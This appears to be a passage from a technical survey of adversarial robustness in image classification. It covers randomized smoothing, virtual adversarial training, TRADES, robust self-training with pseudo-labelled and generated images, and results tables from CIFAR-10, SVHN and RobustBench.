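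With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 0.58, so no ℓ2 attack within the usual budget of 0.5 can change the prediction. The noise has a typical length of 13.9, about 24 times the radius, so the network has to tolerate very large random changes for the guarantee to hold against small adversarial ones. For a linear classifier, the certificate is exact. In the earlier linear example, f keeps its prediction on 99.985% of noisy copies, and the formula gives a radius of 0.90, the true distance to the decision boundary.

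For a deep network, p has to be estimated by sampling. Carmon and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image to compute a lower confidence bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high. If 9,900 of the copies get the same class, the bound is about 0.987, and the certified radius is 0.55 instead of the 0.58 that p = 0.99 would give. Even if all 10,000 agree, the radius cannot exceed 0.80. According to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the main weakness of smoothing is the time that prediction and certification take. Certifying a Wide ResNet 28-10 took Carmon and colleagues 19 hours on two GPUs, while their PGD attack took 30 minutes on four.

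Every perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 lies inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.435. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier therefore resists all of these perturbations if f assigns the same class to at least 96% of noisy copies. At 8/255 the required radius is 1.74, and certifying one image would take about four trillion noisy copies, with f assigning the same class to all of them. More noise would reduce the number of copies needed but also make the images harder to recognise.

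### Unlabelled images and certified accuracy

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that smoothing works poorly with an ordinary network, which misclassifies noisy images. One remedy is to train on noisy images with their usual labels. Carmon and colleagues compared this with stability training on a ResNet-110, using only labelled images. Stability training lowered clean accuracy by about 3 points but raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 by 13 points. A consistency loss with random noise can therefore be very effective when the defence at test time uses the same noise.

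They then used stability training to train a Wide ResNet 28-10 with and without 500,000 pseudo-labelled images. The ranges below are half the difference between the best and worst of three runs.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at ℓ∞ 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 labelled | 77.9% ± 0.1 | 58.6% ± 0.4 |
| 50,000 labelled and 500,000 unlabelled | 80.7% ± 0.3 | 63.8% ± 0.5 |

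Gradient masking cannot explain this 5.2-point gain, because the certificate covers every attack within the budget. About 2 points come from higher clean accuracy, and the rest from certifying a larger share of correct predictions (79% instead of 75%). Training used both pseudo-labels and the noise penalty on the unlabelled images, so the gain does not show what the penalty would achieve without the pseudo-labels.

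Carmon and colleagues also trained with 8,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and the rest unlabelled, and certified accuracy was comparable to that of fully supervised training. However, adding unlabelled images lowered certified accuracy when 80% or more of them were irrelevant, showing none of the ten classes.

More recent work tries to reduce the limitations of randomized smoothing. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explores alternatives to using a single noise level for all images, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to make certification faster.

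### Virtual adversarial training, step by step

Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, replace random noise with an approximation of the worst perturbation. They measure how much a perturbation r changes the prediction:

D(r) = KL( p(x), p(x + r) )

VAT searches for the perturbation r, with ℓ2 norm at most ε, that maximises D(r). Miyato and colleagues call this perturbation "virtually" adversarial because the network's current prediction takes the place of the true label.

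FGSM cannot find it by starting at the image, because the gradient of D is zero there, as it was for the Mixup-LR penalty. An ordinary supervised loss usually has a non-zero gradient because the prediction differs from the label. VAT therefore relies on the curvature of D, using the same quadratic approximation as Mixup-LR. For a two-class linear model with score w·x and probability p for one class, the approximation is

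D(r) ≈ ½ p(1 − p)(w·r)²

In the earlier linear example, the score is 0.5 and p is 0.62. A perturbation of length 1 along w gives D ≈ 0.036, while a random one of the same length gives 0.000012 on average, 1/3,072 as much. More generally, a consistency loss with random perturbations penalises the average curvature over all directions, while VAT penalises the largest curvature.

VAT finds the direction of largest curvature by power iteration, using a trial step of length 10⁻⁶. Mixup-LR later adopted the same method. One iteration was enough for clean accuracy. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four.

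Finally, VAT updates the weights to make p(x + r) more like p(x), treating p(x) and r as constants (stopping the gradient). Otherwise training could also lower the loss by moving the clean prediction towards the perturbed one. Uesato and colleagues tried a similar loss without a stopped gradient or fixed pseudo-labels. The network learned to give every class the same probability on unlabelled images, and test accuracy stayed close to random guessing. But Carmon and colleagues found that stopping the gradient made no difference in their experiments, so the collapse seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

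VAT improves clean accuracy. On the same small network with 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, it reached 85.1%, compared with 81.4% for random perturbations of a tuned length. On a larger network, adding a term that rewards confident predictions raised clean accuracy from 88.6% to 89.5%. That term may also make the network saturate, which is one cause of gradient masking.

### What VAT's robustness test measured

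Miyato and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with and without VAT, generated virtual adversarial examples from each network, and tested both networks on both sets. When the perturbed images were still just recognisable, the VAT network made far fewer errors, including on examples generated from the network trained without VAT.

This test is weak evidence of robustness to a real attack, because its perturbations come from the same one-step method that VAT trains against, and Miyato and colleagues did not run PGD. At very large perturbations, the ordinary network kept its original answer more often than the VAT network did. Its remaining correct answers suggest that the attack was weak, since a strong attack with such a large budget should fool the ordinary network on almost every image. Miyato and colleagues consider the VAT network's behaviour more natural, because the pictures are unrecognisable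 at that size of perturbation.

The perturbation radius is also hard to compare with the usual budgets because Miyato and colleagues whitened the CIFAR-10 images, rescaling them to vary about equally in every direction. A ball around a whitened image becomes an ellipsoid in pixel space, longer in directions where images vary more. Going by the variances that Prach and Lampert measured, VAT's perturbations could reach roughly 16 times as far in the 512 directions of greatest variance as in the others. Small attacks can exploit faint patterns in the low-variance directions, where VAT allows the smallest pixel changes.

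### From one step to many

TRADES uses almost the same penalty as VAT but searches for the perturbation with PGD. The paper that introduced it, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), separates errors on clean images from correct predictions that an attack can change. Its loss has one term for each:

L(x, y) + β max_{δ ∈ S} KL( p(x), p(x + δ) )

The second term pushes the decision boundary away from the training images. It does not use labels, although TRADES originally applied it only to labelled images. When β is small, it can lead to the gradient masking that Li and colleagues found.

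UAT-OT applies this kind of penalty to unlabelled images, with ten PGD steps and a stopped gradient. The gradient of the KL divergence is zero at the image itself, so PGD has to start away from it, but a random start can lead PGD to make the network more confident in its prediction instead of moving towards another class. For example, if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and the random start raises it to 0.85, raising it further to 0.95 also increases the divergence. Uesato and colleagues avoid this by treating the predicted class as the true label during the attack and reducing its margin. Training then minimises the KL divergence at the resulting perturbation.

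They compared UAT-OT with a version of VAT adapted to ℓ∞ attacks, which replaces the power iteration with one FGSM step of size ε. The two methods therefore differ mainly in how strong their search for adversarial perturbations is. The table shows accuracy under a 20-step FGSM attack, calculated from the reported gains.

| Dataset | Labelled / unlabelled images | ε | Labelled images only | Adapted VAT | UAT-OT |
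|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 / 32,000 | 8/255 | 32.5% | about 39.0% | about 45.4% |
| SVHN | 1,000 / 60,000 | 2.55/255 | 66.0% | about 81.3% | about 82.9% |

The stronger search adds 6.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 on SVHN. The smaller perturbation budget on SVHN may explain the smaller gain, since the loss is closer to linear over a short distance, so one step is nearly as good as ten. A stronger attack could change these gaps. The most robust network in the same paper kept 63.7% accuracy under 20-step FGSM, but only 56.3% under an attack that targeted every class in turn with many restarts.

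### Why moving targets may hold training back

Carmon and colleagues also adapted VAT, but they kept the PGD search from TRADES, so their version is closer to UAT-OT than to the one-step VAT. They trained on all 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 500,000 unlabelled images. The first three rows below are for a small Wide ResNet 40-2, and the last two are for a Wide ResNet 28-10. The published TRADES model is a slightly larger 34-10. The attack is PGD with 40 steps and five restarts at 8/255.

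| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, labelled images only | 81.3% | 52.1% |
| Small network, consistency loss on unlabelled images | 81.5% | 53.6% |
| Small network, the same with a strong reward for confidence | 19.1% | 15.4% |
| Large network, TRADES on labelled images only | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Large network, consistency loss on unlabelled images | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Large network, fixed pseudo-labels | 89.7% | 62.5% |

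The consistency loss added only 1.1 to 1.5 points to supervised robust training. Fixed pseudo-labels on the same images did 6 points better. With Gaussian noise and randomised smoothing, the consistency loss again helped a little, and pseudo-labels helped more at every radius. Pseudo-labels outperformed the consistency loss by 3 to 6 points across both kinds of training.

The difference may come from the target. Suppose the network gives an unlabelled picture of a cat probabilities of 0.5 for cat and 0.4 for dog, and an attack changes them to 0.3 and 0.6. The consistency loss pulls the attacked prediction back towards 0.5 and 0.4, which does not make the network more confident that the picture shows a cat. If the gradient is not stopped at the clean prediction, the loss also pulls that prediction towards dog. A pseudo-label of "cat" that stays fixed throughout training pulls the attacked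 prediction all the way towards cat.

A separate network with ordinary training can also provide better labels. Carmon and colleagues took their pseudo-labels from a network with 96.0% clean accuracy, while the network trained with the consistency loss learned from its own predictions and reached only 83.2%. They suggest that robust training never makes the network accurate enough to provide good labels for its own training.

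The attack success rates support this explanation. PGD succeeded on 32% of the correctly classified images with the consistency loss and on 30% with pseudo-labels. If the consistency-trained network's clean accuracy were 89.7% and the attack's success rate against it were unchanged, its robust accuracy would be 60.9%. About 4.4 points of the 6-point gap therefore come from clean accuracy, and only 1.6 from the pseudo-label network's greater resistance to the attack.

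Adding a term that rewards confidence made the results worse, although it helps ordinary VAT. One possible reason is that the network can minimise both the consistency loss and the confidence term by confidently predicting the same class for every unlabelled image. The 19.1% clean accuracy suggests that the network had moved some way towards this solution.

The much larger gain from UAT-OT is consistent with these results. Uesato and colleagues had only 4,000 labels, so their unlabelled images, which came from CIFAR-10 itself, could add much more. Carmon and colleagues already had every CIFAR-10 label, and their extra images came from a noisier collection.

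A fixed target can be a set of class probabilities rather than a single class. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a TRADES loss in which an ordinary network, trained beforehand, provides these probabilities for unlabelled images. This keeps the worst-case search but holds the target fixed.

### Combining better pseudo-labels with a worst-case search

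Most later methods fix the pseudo-labels before adversarial training starts, as *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (2025) describes. Zhang, Wu and Yang's method, WSCAT, does this too, but also keeps a worst-case consistency loss. A Mean Teacher network first labels the unlabelled images. The final network then learns from those labels on clean images, while its second loss term uses PGD to find

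max_{δ ∈ S} [ KL( p(x), p(x + δ) ) + β · contrast(x + δ) ]

The contrast term is large when the network's internal features for the perturbed image differ from those for other images it assigns to the same class as x. The attack therefore searches for a perturbation that changes the features as well as the prediction, and training makes the network resist both changes. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and perturbations of up to 8/255.

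| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | No | 59.0% | 28.1% | 25.4% |
| WSCAT | No | 62.8% | 34.5% | 30.0% |
| Robust self-training | Yes | 73.2% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| WSCAT | Yes | 80.9% | 58.5% | 52.2% |

Robust self-training, Carmon and colleagues' method, uses fixed pseudo-labels. WSCAT leads it by 12.4 points under PGD and 9.3 under AutoAttack, so the PGD results somewhat overstate WSCAT's benefit. Both methods have standard deviations below 0.3 points under AutoAttack.

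Better pseudo-labels account for a little under half of WSCAT's lead over robust self-training. WSCAT takes its pseudo-labels from a Mean Teacher network, and its combined score (the harmonic mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under four attacks) is 59.4%, compared with 49.2% for robust self-training. When Zhang and colleagues took the pseudo-labels from an ordinary supervised network instead, WSCAT's score fell to 54.9%. Mean Teacher provides the better labels even though its own accuracy under AutoAttack is 0%.

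## Adversarial training with unlabelled images

Carmon and colleagues took 500,000 images from the Tiny Images collection and gave them pseudo-labels. Ordinary training on these images gave a network no robustness. Adversarial training on the same images and pseudo-labels raised accuracy under PGD to 62.5%, about seven points above what TRADES had reached with labelled images alone. It seems that a robust classifier needs many more images than an accurate one, but that pseudo-labels are good enough for most of them.

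### Why robustness takes more images

Schmidt, Santurkar and three co-authors proposed the Gaussian model in 2018 to explain why robustness carries over so poorly to new images. It is the two-class problem in which ordinary self-training worked. Each input is a list of d numbers, x = yμ + noise, where y is the label, and the learner's weights are the average of yx.

Suppose every entry of μ is 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ. After n labelled examples, each weight is 1 plus a random error of typical size σ/√n. As before, these errors mostly cancel on clean inputs, but an attacker can exploit all of them. The attack usually fails only once the average absolute weight falls below 1/ε, which takes roughly

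n > (2/π) ε²σ²

With the earlier values (10 million inputs, σ = 100 and ε = 0.25), that is about 400 examples. The formula for robust accuracy gives these results:

| Labelled examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 100% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 99.9% |

With 100 examples the classifier is almost perfect on clean inputs and almost always wrong under attack.

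The gap widens as the input dimension d grows. Schmidt and colleagues set σ² = √(n₀d), so that n₀ examples are enough for reasonable clean accuracy. The number needed for robustness then grows as ε²√(n₀d). They also proved that no learning method can achieve an expected robust accuracy noticeably above 50% with fewer than about ε²√(n₀d)/(8 log d) labelled examples and no other data.

### Why the errors in pseudo-labels average out

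Now suppose the learner has only a few labels, and its first classifier mislabels a share e of the unlabelled examples. Averaging over m pseudo-labelled examples gives the weights

(1 − 2e)μ + noise of size σ/√m

A wrong pseudo-label flips the sign of μ for that example. Wrong labels therefore shrink the signal but leave its direction unchanged.

The noise is harder to analyse because the first classifier computes each pseudo-label from the noisy input. If the noise were strongly related to the pseudo-labels, it would not average out. But a linear classifier's output depends only on the component of the input along its weight vector. In the other d − 1 directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-label, so its average shrinks as 1/√m, as it would with true labels.

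Multiplying all the weights by a constant does not change the predictions, so m pseudo-labelled examples are equivalent to about (1 − 2e)²m labelled ones, where e is the first classifier's error rate. In the example, ten labels give an error rate of 16%, so it takes about 2,150 pseudo-labelled examples to match 1,000 labelled ones. At an error rate of 40%, it would take 25,000.

Carmon and colleagues prove that n₀ labels are enough to achieve a robust error of at most 0.1%, as long as the number of unlabelled examples is within a constant factor of what supervised learning needs. Uesato and colleagues prove a similar result for a setting with less noise, where a single labelled example is enough. The unlabelled examples show the line along which the two classes differ, so the label only has to show which class is at each end.

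Attias, Hanneke and Mansour proved in 2022 that this saving in labels can occur for any distribution of inputs, not only Gaussian clusters, provided that some classifier in the family under consideration is perfectly robust. Their method uses the labels to learn a classifier that is accurate without attacks, labels a large unlabelled set with it, and then runs a supervised robust learner on the result. The unlabelled set must be about as large as the labelled set that a supervised method would need. For some problems, however, the number of labels can be smaller by an arbitrarily large factor, whereas ordinary learning has no such gap in the worst case.

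These theorems concern how many examples are needed, and they don't show whether gradient descent will find a robust network. On real images, ordinary self-training gave no robustness, so the final stage has to use adversarial training.

### Robust self-training, step by step

Carmon and colleagues turned the idea into a three-step method for neural networks:

1. Train a network on the labelled images in the ordinary way. It has to be accurate on clean images, but it does not have to be robust.
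2. Use it to predict a class ŷ for every unlabelled image, and keep these pseudo-labels fixed.
3. Train a second network on both sets with a robust loss, giving the unlabelled images a weight w:

Σ_labelled L_robust(x, y) + w Σ_unlabelled L_robust(x, ŷ)

L_robust was the TRADES loss with β = 6 and ten PGD steps per image. Half of every batch came from CIFAR-10 and half from the Tiny Images, so each unlabelled image counted a tenth as much as a labelled one. Training the second network took 28 hours on four GPUs.

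Uesato and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same method and called it unsupervised adversarial training with fixed targets (UAT-FT). It uses the adversarial loss of Mądry and colleagues instead of TRADES. Their best version, UAT++, adds a consistency loss with moving targets, which they call UAT-OT.

### Gains over supervised training

The table gives accuracy under PGD, except in the rows from Uesato and colleagues, which use a 20-step version of FGSM. The last column gives the accuracy when the same extra images are used with their true labels.

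| Dataset and budget | Source | Labels | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images | With all true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Carmon | 50,000 | 55.4% | 62.5% | – |
| SVHN, 4/255 | Carmon | 73,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Uesato | 4,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, 2.55/255 | Uesato | 1,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

Most of the benefit of extra data comes from the images rather than their labels. In Carmon and colleagues' SVHN experiment, removing the labels from 531,000 images lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points, so the unlabelled images gave 96% of the gain achieved with labels. The corresponding shares in the last two rows are 94% and 91%. Uesato and colleagues report about 98% for both, but that figure is roughly the ratio of accuracy without labels to accuracy with them (54.1 to 55.5, for example), not the share of the improvement.

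SVHN is a favourable case because the extra images are easier than the test images and only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. Carmon and colleagues also chose a perturbation budget of 4/255 because training at 8/255 gave weak and inconsistent results on SVHN.

The supervised network in the first row is the published TRADES model, which is slightly larger than the network Carmon and colleagues used. When they ran TRADES on their own architecture and kept the best network from the run, it reached 54.1%, so the gain over that baseline is 8.4 points instead of 7.1. About 3 of the 7.1 points come from higher clean accuracy and about 4 from greater resistance to the attack, whose success rate fell from 35% to 30%.

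### The same networks under AutoAttack

Stronger attacks have since lowered several of these scores. The AutoAttack figures below come from the RobustBench leaderboard as of April 2026. Uesato and colleagues measured the other TRADES figures, and their strongest attack was MultiTargeted.

| CIFAR-10 model | 20-step attack | Strongest attack in the original comparison | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
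| TRADES, labelled images only | 57.1% | 52.6% | 53.1% |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 unlabelled images | 63.1% | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| UAT++, 200,000 unlabelled images | 63.7% | 56.3% | 56.0% |

Under the 20-step attack, UAT++ looks slightly better than robust self-training. Under AutoAttack it is 3.5 points worse, and its lead over TRADES shrinks from 6.5 points to 3.0. Much of that remaining lead may come from depth, since the UAT++ network has 106 layers and the TRADES network 34. With 34 layers, UAT++ beat TRADES by only 0.8 points under the MultiTargeted attack. (RobustBench lists a shallower architecture for the UAT++ model, but its clean accuracy of 86.46% is exactly that of the 106-layer network.)

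Robust self-training lost three points of accuracy under AutoAttack but kept most of its lead over TRADES, which was 6.5 points under the same attack. Carmon and colleagues had tuned their own attack carefully, and it seemed to have converged, since raising the number of restarts from 5 to 20 lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, to 62.3%. AutoAttack still caused more errors because it uses other losses and other kinds of attack.

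RobustBench does not list the SVHN networks or the networks trained with 4,000 labels. However, Zhang and colleagues compared methods under AutoAttack using 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels, and robust self-training reached 42.9% accuracy, 17.5 points more than TRADES trained on the labelled images alone. A gain of that size leaves little doubt that unlabelled images help when labels are few. The 42.9% is well below Uesato and colleagues' 54.1%, partly because the attack is stronger and the method is different.

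These scores measure robustness only to changes within the budget. Croce and colleagues report that, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog, the robust self-training network classified 31.1% correctly, compared with 74.4% for an ordinary network. But they add that adversarial training helps on average across many kinds of image corruption.

### Images that belong to none of the classes

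Many images collected from the web show none of the ten classes. In the Gaussian model, such images add noise but no signal. If only a share α of the unlabelled examples is relevant, the signal in the weights is multiplied by α, so the learner needs 1/α² times as many examples in total. If half are relevant, it needs four times as many examples, and therefore twice as many relevant ones.

Carmon and colleagues tested this by replacing part of their 500,000 images with random ones from the same collection. With 80% relevant images, robust accuracy rose almost as much as with the original set, and with 50% the gain was still noticeable. With no relevant images, the gain was negligible, but the network did no worse than one trained on labelled images alone.

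Uesato and colleagues had a worse experience with 500,000 images. All the networks below have 34 layers.

| Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | 20-step attack | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 84.9% | 57.1% | 52.6% |
| 100,000 | 86.0% | 59.4% | 52.6% |
| 200,000 | 85.9% | 62.2% | 53.4% |
| 500,000 | 78.3% | 58.0% | 49.0% |

Uesato and colleagues blame the larger share of irrelevant images in their largest set. The selection method may explain why Carmon and colleagues could use just as many images. Uesato and colleagues took images whose search keywords matched a CIFAR-10 class and ranked them by the confidence of an ordinary ten-class network. Such a network has to assign a picture of a teapot to one of its ten classes, and may do so confidently. Carmon and colleagues did not use the keywords, and their eleven-class selection network could reject such a picture. They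 also gave each unlabelled image much less weight.

The relevance of the unlabelled images also matters when labels are scarce. With 4,000 labels, adding 32,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10 raised accuracy to 54.1%, while adding the same number from the web collection raised it to 48.6%.

Adding more unlabelled images brings diminishing returns. In Carmon and colleagues' experiments, 100,000 images gave about half the gain of 500,000. Selecting images carefully can reduce the number needed. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* selects images by clustering their internal features, and achieves nearly the same robust accuracy with a fifth of the unlabelled set as with all of it.

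### How many wrong pseudo-labels training can tolerate

Uesato and colleagues measured the effect of wrong pseudo-labels directly. They split their CIFAR-10 training images in half and used between 500 and 20,000 images from one half to train labelling networks, whose error rates ranged from 48% down to 7%. They used the other half, with 4,000 true labels and 16,000 pseudo-labels, for adversarial training.

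Robust accuracy hardly changed for pseudo-label error rates between 7% and 23%. Even with 48% of the pseudo-labels wrong, it was 6.3 points higher than the best supervised baseline's. Replacing correct labels with random wrong ones instead also left robust accuracy nearly flat up to an error rate of 20%, and lowered it by less than ten points when half the labels were wrong. In ordinary training, which is much more sensitive to label errors, each extra point of pseudo-label error lowered clean accuracy by 0.78 points.

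Their explanation uses the risk bound that splits adversarial risk into clean errors and changes of prediction. If the labelling network mislabels a cat as a dog, adversarial training trains the final network to predict "dog" for every small perturbation of that picture. This prediction is wrong but stable, and the unlabelled set mainly helps the network learn to be stable around many images. The true labels can still train the network to distinguish the classes.

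Carmon and colleagues reached a similar result by removing labels. With 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels and about 540,000 unlabelled images, robust self-training matched the robust accuracy of the best supervised network with 50,000 labels. With 2,000 labels, its robust accuracy was only two points lower. These results slightly overstate how well the method works with few labels, because the network that selected the Tiny Images was trained on all 50,000 labels.

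The tolerance has limits. Zhang and colleagues' method, WSCAT, did clearly better with pseudo-labels from Mean Teacher than with those from a supervised network, even though the two networks' test errors, 12% and 21%, were both in the range where Uesato and colleagues saw little effect. One reason may be that WSCAT's combined score includes clean accuracy, which wrong labels harm directly. Another may be that only 8% of WSCAT's training images had true labels, compared with a fifth in Uesato and colleagues' experiment.

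### Robust overfitting

In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test images often peaks and then falls while clean accuracy continues to rise, a pattern called robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually keeps improving or levels off. Robust overfitting is consistent with the Gaussian model, in which a learner can have plenty of data for clean accuracy but far too little for robustness.

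Carmon and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell at the end of training when they trained their large network on CIFAR-10's labelled images alone. With the settings they used for self-training, the final network had 85.8% clean accuracy and 50.8% accuracy under PGD. When they switched to the original TRADES settings and kept the network that did best on validation images, clean accuracy was 84.5% and accuracy under PGD was 54.1%. When they added 500,000 unlabelled images, robust accuracy did not fall at the end of training.

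Heavier augmentation was a poor substitute for new images. In a similar supervised run, a network trained with the usual crops and flips had 47.5% accuracy under PGD. AutoAugment, a set of strong distortions that greatly improves ordinary training, left accuracy almost unchanged at 47.4%. Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, raised it to 51.2% but only partly prevented the overfitting.

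Any supervised baseline should therefore use early stopping. Otherwise, a comparison attributes to the unlabelled images a gain that early stopping alone could have produced. Here, the unlabelled images still add 8.4 points over the early-stopped baseline. Zhang and colleagues used early stopping for every method, so their gains also do not come merely from avoiding a collapse late in training.

With enough extra data, networks can underfit. Uesato and colleagues found that their networks then had low robust accuracy even on the training images, which means the networks were too small. With 200,000 unlabelled images, increasing the depth from 34 layers to 70 and then 106 raised accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack from 53.4% to 55.0% and then 56.3%.

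### When labels are scarce

The original form of robust self-training makes poor use of a small labelled set, because its first network learns from the labelled images alone. Carmon and colleagues suggested training that network with a semi-supervised method, and later work has done so.

Yang, Kong and Kim's 2023 method for training when few labels are available first trains a semi-supervised teacher network. It then trains the robust network to match the teacher's predicted probabilities (distillation), with an adaptively weighted penalty on changes in the robust network's own predictions. With 4,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels (8%), the robust network's clean and robust accuracy were comparable to those of supervised adversarial training with all the labels.

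SNORD, a distillation method from 2024, uses modern semi-supervised techniques to improve the pseudo-labels and limit the damage from wrong ones. With fewer than 50 CIFAR-10 labels, it reached 90% of the robust accuracy of full supervision under AutoAttack at 8/255. On CIFAR-100, it needed just under 2% of the labels to reach the same relative accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on harder datasets. The table gives each method's accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, and the last column is for 100 ImageNet classes at 32 × 32 pixels. PUAT trains the classifier together with a generative network that produces the adversarial examples.

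| Training | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 10,000 labels | ImageNet subset, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, labelled images only | 25.4% | 11.3% | 1.4% |
| Robust self-training | 42.9% | 16.6% | 3.7% |
| PUAT | 44.5% | 17.4% | 5.3% |
| WSCAT | 52.2% | 21.9% | 7.3% |

On CIFAR-10, WSCAT with 4,000 labels comes within a percentage point of the published TRADES network, which used all 50,000 labels and a larger architecture. On the ImageNet subset, adding the unlabelled images raises robust accuracy fivefold, but only to 7.3%. This is partly because clean accuracy is only 34.6%, but the attack also succeeds on 79% of the images that the network classifies correctly, compared with 35% on CIFAR-10.

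Relying less on pseudo-labels also helps in WSCAT's contrast term, which compares an attacked image with others of the same class. When Zhang and colleagues grouped images by the fixed pseudo-labels instead of the network's current predictions, the combined score on CIFAR-10 fell from 59.4% to 57.2%.

### From collected images to generated ones

The supply of relevant images to collect is limited. Carmon and colleagues doubted that the Tiny Images collection held many more than 500,000 relevant pictures, and its creators withdrew it in 2020 because it contained offensive images and labels. Researchers turned to generative models, which learn from the CIFAR-10 training images and can then produce as many new ones as needed. The label for each new image is either the class requested from the generator or a pseudo-label that a classifier assigns afterwards. The rest of the procedure matches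 the last step of robust self-training.

RobustBench has enough entries that use the same architecture, a Wide ResNet 70-16, to show the change. The entries come from several papers and also differ in other training details.

| Images added to CIFAR-10 | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2020 | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Collected | 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Collected, with better augmentation | 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
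| 1 million generated | 2021 | 88.5% | 64.2% |
| 100 million generated | 2021 | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million generated by a newer model | 2023 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

In 2021, training with generated images gave almost as high a robust accuracy as training with collected ones, but a lower clean accuracy. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) exceeded the collected-image results on both measures with half as many generated images, so the quality of the generator matters as well as the number of images. On the smaller architecture that Carmon and colleagues used, 20 million images from the newer type of generator give 67.3% robust accuracy, compared with their 59.5%.

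Generated images show that robust training needs little new information. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 has no information about cats beyond the 50,000 training images, but it fills the space between and around those images with plausible variations. These variations give the network many more points at which to learn a stable prediction and make the training images much harder to memorise.

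In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues varied the mix of real and generated images used to train a vision transformer, a type of network that overfits easily on small datasets. They had 50 million generated images and attacked the network with 40 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Share of generated images in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
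|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.2% | 56.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 62.6% |
| 50% | 93.3% | 71.3% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 73.8% |
| 100% | 94.4% | 73.6% |

Leaving out the real images lowered accuracy under PGD by only 0.2 points. PGD somewhat overstates robustness in these results. The same architecture, trained for twice as long with 80% generated images, scored 71.3% under AutoAttack. Wu and colleagues also used the last network of each run instead of stopping early, which would have been a serious mistake with CIFAR-10's own images.

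### The current leaders

As of April 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at 8/255 was a Wide ResNet 94-16 from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). It was trained on 300 million generated images and has 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. In July 2026, Bunzel found only entries published between 2018 and 2024 on the list.

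Bunzel's figure of 75.3% for the most robust model comes from a variant of the same network. MeanSparse (2024) produces this variant by adding an operation to the trained network that removes small variations in its internal features. This raises accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.7% to 75.3%. However, an attack that replaces the added operation with a smooth approximation (BPDA) lowers the variant's accuracy to 73.1%, slightly below the original network's, so RobustBench ranks the variant second.

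Wu and colleagues report a higher score for a model that is not on the leaderboard. Their largest transformer, trained for 10,000 epochs, has 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% accuracy under AutoAttack. They describe this as 3.9 points above the previous best, but that comparison is with a model from 2023, and the current first entry is only 1.3 points behind. No one has yet published an adaptive attack on their model. Longer training contributed more than size. After 2,000 epochs, the same transformer reached 72.2% under AutoAttack and a smaller one reached 71.3%.

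The top entries used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels and extra images from generators, so their results don't show how well adversarial training works when labels are scarce. WSCAT, which used 4,000 labels and no images from outside CIFAR-10, scores more than 20 points lower under AutoAttack. The effect of adding tens of millions of generated images with so few labels remains to be measured, and the generator would also have to be trained without most of the labels.
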